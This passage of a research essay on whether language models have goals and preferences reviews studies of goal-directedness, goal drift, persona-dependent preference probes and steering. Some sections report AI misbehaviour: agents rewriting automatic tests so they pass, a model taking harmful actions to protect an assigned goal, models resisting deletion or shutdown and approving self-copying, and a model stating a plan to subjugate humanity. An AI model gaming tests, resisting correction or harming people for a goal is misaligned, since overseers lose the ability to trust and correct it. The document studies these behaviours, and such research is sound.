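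No pellets came out during this final test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now produced food they disliked. They had learned separately that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets made them ill, and they had to combine the two. Adams reported the following year that longer training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its appeal, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing out of habit, although the movement looked the same in both groups.

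The same test could work for an agent. Suppose a manager asks it to collect sales figures from twelve regions for a report. After the fourth region, it receives a message that the report is cancelled, with no instruction to stop. If the agent is collecting the figures for the report, it should stop or ask what to do. If it is only continuing a routine, it will move on to the fifth region. The request has to include the reason for the work, because an agent told only to "collect the figures" would be right to carry on.

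The researcher would need several versions of the message, because a model may have learned to stop whenever the word "cancelled" appears.

| News after the fourth region | If it acts for the report | If it acts from habit | If it reacts to the word "cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| This report is cancelled | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| A different report is cancelled | Continues | Continues | Stops |
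| The report's only reader has left and nobody will replace her | Stops or asks | Continues | Continues |
| The report will cover only the north | Collects only northern figures | Continues | Continues |

The researcher could also send the news earlier or later. After forty nearly identical searches, the most likely continuation of the agent's record may be another search. Such repetition would resemble the overtrained rats' habit, but it would come from the prompt rather than a change in the model's weights.

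Nobody appears to have published such a test on language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) mentions devaluation among the tests psychologists use, but its experiments use other methods. A model that passed would show that it can pursue an assigned goal flexibly. It might still have no preference about whether anyone writes the report, since it could be stopping only because the manager no longer wants the figures.

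### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. The researcher first guesses a goal and writes it as a utility function, then imagines agents that pursue this goal more or less reliably but otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the system's actions than chance does.

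For example, an agent in a maze has four possible moves, only one of which leads towards the exit. It makes that move 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. Chance would give each move 25 per cent. In bits, the improvement in prediction is

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.25) + 0.15 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 1.15

An agent that moves at random scores 0, and one that always heads for the exit scores 2.

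The researcher has to limit the allowed goals. Otherwise a twitching robot would get the maximum score for Shah's utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does. The measure also doesn't separate trying from succeeding, so an agent that does its best to reach the exit but reads maps badly would get a low score for that goal.

Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and compare what the model achieves with what its measured skills would allow:

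GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result achievable with the model's skills. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 8, 9 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 18 and 19 cm, so choosing at random gives an average of 18 cm. The model can measure the blocks, but the measurements are noisy. When its only job is to estimate heights, its estimates identify the best pair nine times in ten and the second-best pair otherwise, so *R*\* is 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 18 = 18.9 cm. In the full task it picks the best pair only six times in ten and the second-best pair otherwise, so *R* is 18.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is (18.6 − 18) /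 (18.9 − 18), or about 0.67.

A second model estimates heights less accurately, and its skills would allow an average of only 18.5 cm. If its towers do average 18.5 cm, it scores 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The first task was to build the tallest tower. The second was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which takes some thought because the number of arrangements grows quickly with the number of blocks. In the third, the model also had to build the two towers, while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined the other three.

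Most models fell short of using their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. On the tasks that required measuring, their scores were so close to 1, which would mean full use, that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. The models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

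The score also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but it did no better than other models when building was part of the larger planning task, so its score there was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. The ranking was also similar when the researchers counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except among the Gemini models.

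The researchers also tried encouragement, as Zhou and Ackerman later did. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model didn't come close to performing as well as its skills allowed.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. The score measures only how far the model serves the goal in the prompt, so it would fall if the model served a different one. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and either aim could discourage a model from measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that wants food but also has to save energy.

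The formula also depends on measuring skill correctly. If a model tries harder on the large task than on the small ones, its score will be too high. A model might also know how to do each part but not how to fit the parts together, although the researchers read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right plan. The experiments left out models trained to reason at length because these kept inventing the simulator's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore apply to a type of model that developers had already begun to replace.

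The formula also can't detect habits. Some of the weaker models got stuck in loops and measured the same block over and over. Counting measurements would make them look unusually persistent, so the researchers used medians to limit this effect. Devaluation would be a better check. If a model were told that a block was no longer available, it would stop measuring that block if it was trying to build a tall tower.

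### A model in a maze

Behaviour shows whether an agent reaches its goal, but not what it believed on the way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They asked the model to reach a marked square, one move at a time, in text mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They showed it the whole maze and could calculate the best moves from any square.

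The model made a best move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. It did so every time in mazes with no walls, but only two thirds of the time in the densest ones. We would expect this pattern from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds some mazes hard.

A system could also succeed by following a fixed rule, such as heading for the bottom right corner. To test for this, the researchers rotated and reflected the mazes, and swapped the start and the goal, which changes the correct moves but not the difficulty. The model did about equally well each time, so it was not relying on any such rule. However, the researchers made these changes only between runs. Moving the goal halfway through a run would come closer to devaluation, because the model would have to abandon a route it had already started.

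The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue one thing as a means to another. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few bad moves in these mazes, but three quarters of those took it towards the key.

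In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, against 76 per cent in the same maze without the key, but with about a hundred runs of each, that gap could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, since players of computer games usually need to collect them. If so, its training had given it a mild attraction to keys, even though its instructions gave it no reason to collect one. That might be the beginning of a preference, or only an association that sometimes interferes with the task. To find out, the researchers could make the key take a few extra steps to reach, then see whether the model still collects it.

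They also used a classifier like the one in the Othello experiment to read, from inside the network, what was on each square of the maze. Just before the model began reasoning, the classifier was right about 70 per cent of the time. It was poor at locating walls, but on average it placed both the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, even in the largest mazes.

The researchers then treated this blurred map as the model's belief about the maze and worked out the best moves on it. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were right on the map. They conclude that many of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the four moves are often equally good in an open maze, so even a wrong map would make many bad moves look right. A comparison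 with randomly blurred maps would show how much of the figure is due to chance.

The model's internal activity changed as it reasoned. After the reasoning, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a different classifier's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from about 42 to 66 per cent. The model seems to have kept less of the map in a readable form once it had decided what to do.

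On the representation account, a goal has to drive action as well as appear in the network. The evidence that it drives action here is weak. The researchers replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the classifier had found the map had no effect on the model's moves. Changing every layer at once affected them, but only at certain points in the text, such as where the model read the maze. Replacing that much activity is almost like showing the network a different maze. The classifier may therefore have found information that the model had but did not use in that form.

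### Losing the goal on long tasks

A maze takes perhaps thirty moves, but agents now work on tasks that take people days. Over that many steps, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this by giving agents a goal in a simulated stock market, then pressuring them to pursue a different one. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

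As the agents drifted, they also became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the record. This looks more like habit than a change of mind. An agent that has bought oil shares thirty times may buy them again because the record is full of such purchases, even if its instructions now favour something else.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same simulated market. The models mostly resisted the pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many took its trades as a guide and continued in the same direction. We would expect a person who took over a colleague's portfolio to correct it if she found that it broke the client's instructions.

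An agent must resist drifting from its goal to finish a long task, whether or not the task requires it to want anything, but this resistance is poor evidence of a preference. Developers can often reduce drift by having the software repeat the instructions at regular intervals, and an agent that needs this keeps to its goal only with outside help. An agent that noticed and corrected its own drift would be better evidence, because it would be treating the goal as a standard for its own behaviour.

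### Goals that nobody assigned

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the system its goal. To see what a system would pursue when left to choose, they need to give it instructions that don't specify a goal.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes share hidden parts, so learning one can help with another. After some practice, the player has 144 rounds to attempt any of the potions, followed by a surprise test on all six. Players earn nothing for learning a recipe, so their choices reflect what they find worth doing.

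The researchers compared 175 people with fifty runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments. The people gradually explored the potions and learned to make them. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. The people also differed a good deal from one another, while runs of the same model were much alike.

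The difference remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original experiment, helped only a little. The conclusion also held for GPT-5.4, which could play the human version of the game on a screen.

The results complicate Wang and colleagues' finding that models avoid tedious work. Making the same potion a hundred times sounds tedious, yet most models settled into something like it. One explanation is that training rewards models for correct answers, and repeating a known recipe gives a correct answer every time. A model that plays this way would be pursuing a goal, but the goal would be success rather than learning. A different version of the game could test this, for example by telling the player that potions it has already made no longer count.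 If the model then explored, it would have been playing for success, but if it kept making the same potion, habit would be a better explanation.

These results are little evidence of whether the models have goals of their own, because the prompt told them to pick a potion, which limited their freedom. A person who always made the same potion would also have a preference. The experiment does count against the idea that models trained on human writing automatically acquire human curiosity. This bears on the 2022 prize essayist's view that general intelligence depends on finding new problems, since most of the models did little to look for them, at least in this game.

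### Which goal is a cheating agent pursuing?

An agent can also be very effective at pursuing a goal its user did not intend. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own safety tests, including how often each agent cheats on its tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent.

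Cheating separates two goals that usually go together. A programmer who asks an agent to fix some software wants the software to work, and uses automatic tests to check that it does. An honest repair achieves both goals, but an agent can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass, without fixing the software. That agent would be rated highly goal-directed if the measure were passed tests, and a failure if it were working software.

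A model that often cheats may still have goals, because it may have learned to pursue the signal that developers use to reward it. There are also more mundane explanations. The model may not understand that a shortcut is forbidden, or it may give up on a hard task and produce something that looks finished. Low rates of cheating are ambiguous too. A model that never cheats may care about the user's purpose, follow a rule against cheating, or recognise that it is in a test.

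Researchers could also use devaluation here by telling the agent, before it starts, that the automatic tests are broken, that nobody will look at their results, and that a colleague will use the software that afternoon. An agent that wanted to pass the tests would then have no reason to tamper with them. One that still did would probably be repeating a behavior it learned in training. How much the rate of tampering changed would be better evidence of the agent's goal than the rate alone.

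### Protecting an assigned goal

Some safety researchers worry more about agents that hold on to their goals too firmly than about agents that lose them. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in conflicts where it had to either do something harmful or lose its assigned goal.

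They first asked the model to compare goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms by how severe they were. They then used the Bradley–Terry method to fit a score to each goal and each harm from these answers. Together, the two scores explained more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The model leaned more towards the harmful action when it rated the goal as more important, and more towards refusing when it rated the harm as more severe.

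The model therefore weighed its assigned goal against other considerations, instead of always obeying it or always dropping it. However, these were choices between short descriptions, and Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's rankings of outcomes do not always affect how well it works. Jaipersaud and Creager tested part of the link between choices and behavior. When the model chose between the two options and then had to act by using a tool, its choice predicted the action almost perfectly.

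The setting changed the results, as it did in the choice experiments. Adding a fictional background made the model more likely to refuse, though the ranking of conflicts by risk stayed largely the same. Harmful actions were more common when the model had to act through a tool instead of replying in words, and less common when it had to discover the conflict for itself.

The rate of harmful actions in this last result is the share of runs in which the model reaches either outcome, harm or refusal, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it chooses harm. If a model reaches an outcome in 20 per cent of runs and chooses harm in half of them, the rate is 10 per cent. A model that reaches an outcome in every run and chooses harm in 10 per cent of them has the same rate, but is far more willing to refuse. In the agent experiments, the low rates came mostly from runs in which the model reached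 neither outcome, not from refusals. A more capable agent might finish more of those runs, so a low rate in this model is weak evidence that a stronger one would rarely choose harm.

The model need not have wanted anything for itself to behave this way, because the researchers supplied the goal it protected. It may have been serving the goal or whoever had assigned it. Researchers could test which by having the user withdraw the goal just before the conflict. A model that was serving the user would then have no reason to do harm to protect the goal.

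## Whether a preference belongs to the model, its role or its instructions

A model that chooses a maths problem over a short story may have a lasting disposition to favour maths. It may also be playing a character who would favour maths, reacting to the wording of the request, or repeating a pattern common in human writing. All four would produce the same choice, so offering the choice again cannot show which one is responsible. The difference matters for predicting the model's choices, because a preference that belongs to the helpful-assistant persona may disappear when a user asks for a different character.

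| Possible source | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | Offer the same choice to a different persona | The choice changes with the persona |
| The wording of the request | Reword the request but keep the options and persona | The choice changes with the wording |
| Imitation of human text | Compare the model before and after assistant training | The pattern exists before the training |
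| A lasting disposition of the model | Alter the internal state that seems to drive the choice | The choice changes, and the same state has the same effect across personas and wordings |

These sources can overlap. A persona may imitate characters in human writing, and a lasting disposition may appear only in some personas. Rewording is the easiest check, and the economic games showed how much a choice can change when the same payoffs are described differently. The last check requires finding and changing the internal state.

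### Probing and steering

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the network's activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. For preferences, it predicts the utility of a task from the activations *x* that the task produces:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Suppose there were only three activations, with *w* = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and *b* = 0.1. A task that produces the activations (2, −1, 3) scores 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A task that produces (1, 1, 4) scores 2.4, so the probe predicts that the model will choose the second task.

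An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the preference, but the network may not use that information, as the maze experiments suggested. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its choice changes. Adding 2*w* to the first task's activations gives (3, 1, 3.4), which raises its score to 3.28. Adding a positive multiple of *w* always raises the score, but if the model switches to the first task, the change in its activations must have caused the switch.

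### A preference direction in Gemma

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They drew pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, which included real users' requests, competition maths and harmful requests, and had the models choose one task from each pair and complete it. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks.

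The probe's predictions for other tasks correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlation was still 0.83. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

A probe could do well by detecting what a task is about, since Gemma likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on a separate network that represents the content of text, and it was less accurate. They also changed what Gemma favoured while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt told Gemma that it adored or hated cheese, the change in a cheese task's score closely followed the change in how often Gemma chose it (*r* = 0.95). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that subject had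 the largest change in score of the fifty tasks.

The researchers steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracting it from those for the other. The largest changes, 6 per cent of the typical size of an activation, moved the share of trials in which Gemma chose the steered task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

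The researchers chose that range after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures may be inflated. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even when Gemma had little preference between the tasks. Gilg and colleagues later compared twenty layers of the network and found that steering worked best well before the layer where the probe was most accurate, which may explain much of the improvement. None of the steering methods they tried had a similar effect on Qwen.

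This is better evidence of a preference on the representation account than the maze study provided, at least for Gemma. But the direction might make a task more noticeable instead of more attractive, which Gilg and colleagues accept they have not ruled out. They could test this by asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid. Gemma should name the steered task less often if the direction makes it attractive, and more often if the direction only draws attention to it.

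### When the persona changes

Gemma adopts its assistant persona by default. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" left its ranking of tasks almost unchanged (*r* = 0.98). Gilg and colleagues also had it play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. The sadist's ranking correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (*r* = −0.15).

The probe's predictions for the sadist had a correlation of 0.24 with the sadist's own ranking. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, this correlation should also have been slightly negative. The result is evidence that the two characters share some of the mechanisms behind their choices, but not many, because the correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the sadist's ranking.

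Steering with the assistant's direction worked on all six characters. On average, it moved the share of trials in which they chose the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent. It could even make the sadist choose helpful tasks, which counts against the suggestion that the direction simply makes Gemma follow its character description more closely.

The researchers also gave Gemma completed answers to 500 harmful requests and to harmless versions of them. The harmless versions scored 4.52 points higher when Gemma was the assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher when it was the sadist. The probe on the separate text network favoured the harmless versions in both cases, so the text alone does not explain the reversal. However, the scores reversed only in Gemma after it had read a completed answer. In Qwen, and in Gemma before the answer, the gap only shrank.

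Gilg and colleagues found that probes trained on different personas each leaned towards the ranking of the persona they were trained on. Some people think of a model's personas as masks worn by a single hidden agent, in which case the probes might all have leaned towards that agent's ranking. The finding is only modest evidence against a hidden agent, because the study covered seven personas on one model and such an agent might not rank chatbot tasks.

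Further training, like a prompt, can give a model a persona. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes for the assistant and the sadist could not predict each other's choices. But in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe worked to some extent on every character that other researchers had trained into it. Whether characters share a mechanism may depend on the model, its size or how strongly training has fixed the character.

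### Choices that follow a hidden state

Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's activations while it was reading the options. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an internal state that has already ended can affect a later choice. Valence is how good or bad a state is. Berg and Kaiser had a language model write short passages about people in pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. For each model they tested, they subtracted the average activations for the unpleasant passages from those for the pleasant ones, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that runs from bad to good.

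The model then visited two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and described each visit. The researchers steered it along the valence direction during its visits to one zone, then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, but it also made its descriptions of the zone more cheerful, so the model might have based its choice only on what it had written.

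To rule out this explanation, Berg and Kaiser used descriptions that the model had written without steering. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word. They steered the model only while it built this cache for the passages about one zone. The text was the same in all conditions, and the steering was off when the model chose. The choice still shifted with the direction and strength of the steering in five of the seven models.

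When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in each of those five models, so the steering had done more than make the zone more noticeable. Random directions and directions for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors had much smaller effects. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a reliable effect, so no single model has yet shown both this result and the strong steering that Gilg and colleagues found.

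These results show that an internal state can drive a choice without leaving any trace in the text, which is difficult to explain as a reaction to wording. But the state does not seem to belong to the model as a personal memory would, because the models seem to have learned that a zone was good rather than that they had felt good there. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. The steering also changed which zone the model expected a third person, Sam, to choose, although Sam had never been to either zone.

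In a final experiment, one model, OLMo-2-32B, could use a tool to remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It did so on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, 21 per cent under weaker negative steering, about 7 per cent under steering in random directions, and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. When given a tool to apply the adjustment, it did not seek out positive steering reliably more often than an unsteered model did. In one run it removed the adjustment while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The experiment did not hold the text constant, so the model may have noticed that its writing had become gloomy and tried to fix it, as an assistant trying to do good work would.

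### Before and after assistant training

Berg and Kaiser used published versions of OLMo from several stages of training to see when the link between valence and choice appeared. The link was nearly absent in the base model. It grew somewhat after training on example answers, and most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more probable. The valence direction was almost the same at every stage. The network had therefore learned from text to represent good and bad states, and later training connected this representation to its choices.

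The earlier report on Gemma found something similar with probes. A probe on the base model's activations predicted the finished assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the assistant's own activations. The gap was widest on subjects that developers train models to handle carefully, such as harmful requests. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests two explanations. The base model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, or it may represent plain facts about tasks that assistant training later turns into preferences.

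Imitation therefore explains only part of these preferences. Much of their content came from text, and training determined which parts would affect the assistant's choices. As with Fortnow's point about training, this origin doesn't settle whether the preferences exist.

### Can a model describe its own preferences?

If a model's preferences belong to a character that a text could specify, the model might be able to write that text. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this with ten models in *The Quine Test*, named after quines, which are computer programs that print their own code. One model describes itself, another receives the description as its instructions, and the researchers check whether the second model then makes the same choices as the first.

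Researchers tested pairs of models on 110 choices, such as whether a headline should give a memorable round figure or the exact one. For each choice, they compared how often the two models picked each option, then combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rates. A model tested twice scored 0.979 against itself, while different models scored about 0.89 against each other before reading any description.

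Reading another model's self-description did not help a model copy its choices. With descriptions of about 500 words, the average score fell by 0.018. Descriptions of 100 or 2,000 words did no better, nor did telling the second model to answer exactly as the described model would. One model's score fell from 0.886 to 0.831, which means it moved further from the model it was supposed to copy. But a list of the first model's actual answers raised the scores to about 0.96, so instructions could change a model's choices when they contained the right information.

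Babu and colleagues also gave models a character through a written policy of about 150 words, such as one that favoured caution and human oversight. A model's description of itself in character raised another model's score by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy itself did (0.198). However, the policies had moved the models far from their usual choices, which left much more room for improvement. A model with a policy in its prompt could also just paraphrase it.

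A written description can therefore convey a model's assigned character, but not most of its default preferences. This is evidence against the view that those preferences are a script the model can recite. It does not show that they lie deeper than a persona, because training can build a character into a model's weights without enabling the model to describe that character accurately. People might fail the same test, though the researchers did not test them. A woman who wrote 500 words about herself would probably not mention whether she likes round numbers in headlines, so a stranger following her description would have to guess.

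The result casts more doubt on self-reports. Reading its own description even moved a model away from its usual choices, lowering its average score when compared with itself from 0.979 to 0.918.

### Preferences from a new self-image

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models said they were and measured the effect on their preferences. They trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues in which the assistant identified itself with one thing. Different versions of the models learned to identify with different things, such as their weights, the running process, their goal, their stable preferences or their whole family of models. The dialogues stated what would count as the end of that self, but the researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value.

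The trained models then read proposals to end different parts of their deployment. Models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. For models that identified with their goal, the increase was 8 points. Most models became no more protective of things they did not identify with.

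The models' preferences were also consistent with their new self-image. Models that identified with their weights accepted being shut down in 74 per cent of answers if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. Untrained models approved making a copy of themselves 15 per cent of the time, even though the copy would bring no benefit. Models whose supposed self could exist in several places approved it 42 to 53 per cent of the time.

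These were stated preferences about hypothetical situations, and no model had the means to copy itself or prevent its deletion. Still, they show that a preference can appear even when no training example expressed it. The models may already have had a disposition to protect themselves and learned a new belief about what they were, which would fit Jebari and Lundborg's view that new desires come from existing ones as beliefs change. Or they may have learned from stories that characters usually resist their own end, and written what such a character would say. Giving the models control of a simulated process, with a penalty for keeping it running, would show whether the preference affects their actions as well as their answers.

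### Favourites from an invented character

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences with a known and arbitrary source. The researchers wrote documents about an invented character called Acaciawl, whose favourite animal is the owl and whose favourite tree is the acacia. Training a model on these documents did not make it express either preference. The researchers then trained it to answer that its favourite animal was the owl, without mentioning trees, and it began to name the acacia as its favourite tree. A model given only the owl training never did so.

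Other invented characters had the same effect. One was an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After the model had read about the alien, training it only to express an interest in quantum mechanics also led it to state that it aimed to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and two models, the untrained trait appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. Training the model to prefer cats instead of owls left the acacia preference at zero.

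The researchers' instructions for the Acaciawl documents included the rule that anything whose favourite animal is not the owl has no favourite tree. Ordinary text seldom links two traits so explicitly, and it is unclear how often this happens by accident. The models also only stated their favourites. But to someone who did not know how the finished model had been trained, its preference for the acacia would have looked unassigned. So even if a preference appears in neither a model's instructions nor its assistant training, it may belong to a character described in the model's training text rather than to the model itself.

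### Who has the preference?

The philosopher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, if a chatbot writes that it wants to survive, the want belongs to the character, just as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. Babu and colleagues describe this view as a way of thinking about chatbots, not a prediction that their test could refute. The view fits Hahm's invented characters well but is less informative about the default assistant, a role that the model plays for nearly everyone and that training has built into its weights.

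David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to discuss how these states explain behaviour without first settling whether they are genuine. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on one machine.

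Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the prefix "quasi-" only postpones the question of whether a model really has a belief, and thinks the search for a physical location is futile. The first objection matters most for the feeling account of preference, because on the choice account a quasi-desire that reliably governs what a system chooses is already a preference.

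Even if each conversation has its own quasi-agent, these agents are so alike that general claims about a model are still possible. In the Quine test, fresh runs of the same model gave nearly identical answers. Saying that a model prefers fiction can therefore mean that its default assistant would show this preference in almost every conversation. Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas are more likely than models to be the kind of thing whose interests could matter morally, because a persona's preferences are more consistent.

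The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more sceptical. Keeling and Street (2026) call his view illusionism about characters, because it treats the character as something the user projects onto the text. Birch points out that several models may produce different parts of one conversation, and argues that no single mind could then lie behind the character. This objection is strong when a company switches between models that choose differently, since the preferences might change while the name and manner stay the same. It is weaker when every machine runs the same model on the same conversation, because each would continue with much the same preferences.

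### A warning from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It argues that the earlier researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals. One famous chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, learned to make many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings, he found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to ones his teachers had just made.

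The recordings showed that Nim's signs were poor evidence of grammar, the ability in dispute, although he often signed for food and clearly wanted to eat it. Striking statements from language models also need to be checked for what they are evidence of. In Hahm's experiment, a model announced an alarming plan to subjugate humanity, and comparing it with models that had not read the documents revealed where the plan came from. Gilg and colleagues report that strong steering made Gemma turn away work as beneath it, but their counts of thousands of choices are better evidence of preference than this memorable response.

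### Preferences that change with the role

A model's preference can be real even if it changes with the persona, because people's preferences also depend on their roles. A football referee may support one of the teams when she is off duty but want only to make the right decisions during a match. Her preference at work is real, since she trains for it and would be upset to get a decision wrong.

The referee also remembers both roles and can weigh them against each other. She might refuse to referee her own team, or give up the job if it made her miserable. A model, by contrast, usually takes on whatever role the prompt gives it. A paragraph about Damien Kross was enough to make Gemma favour tasks that its assistant persona avoids. If nothing in the model favours one role over another, its preferences belong to the roles, and the model itself has only the ability to play those roles.

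If the assistant is only a character, its preferences belong to that character rather than to the model, and the character may last no longer than a conversation. This does not show that AI systems have no preferences. Anyone who raises this objection still has to explain why the character's choices are consistent, why a change inside the network can redirect them, and why they return in nearly every new conversation.

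Researchers could look for preferences about roles by adapting Berg and Kaiser's removal tool. They would give a model a range of tasks under many different personas, along with a tool that cancels the current persona. If the model cancelled a sadist persona mostly when it had to be kind, and a mathematician persona mostly when it had to write romantic comedies, its choices would reflect each persona's preferences. If it cancelled both mostly when a task would seriously hurt someone, even though the sadist's instructions favour cruelty, that would be evidence of a preference the model carries across roles.

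## What preferences show about how near general intelligence is

A rat passes one test of preference if it presses a lever less once the food has lost its appeal, yet nobody thinks rats are close to general intelligence. Nobody seems to have tried this test on a language model, but a machine could pass every test of preference and still be far from AGI. The argument about AGI depends instead on its step 1, which implies that a machine without preferences cannot be generally intelligent. Richard Sutton accepts something close to this, because he thinks intelligence consists in achieving goals. Eric Drexler thinks intelligence needs no goals of its own. Nate Soares thinks any system able to finish long and difficult tasks will behave as if it wants things.

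### Sutton on prediction and goals

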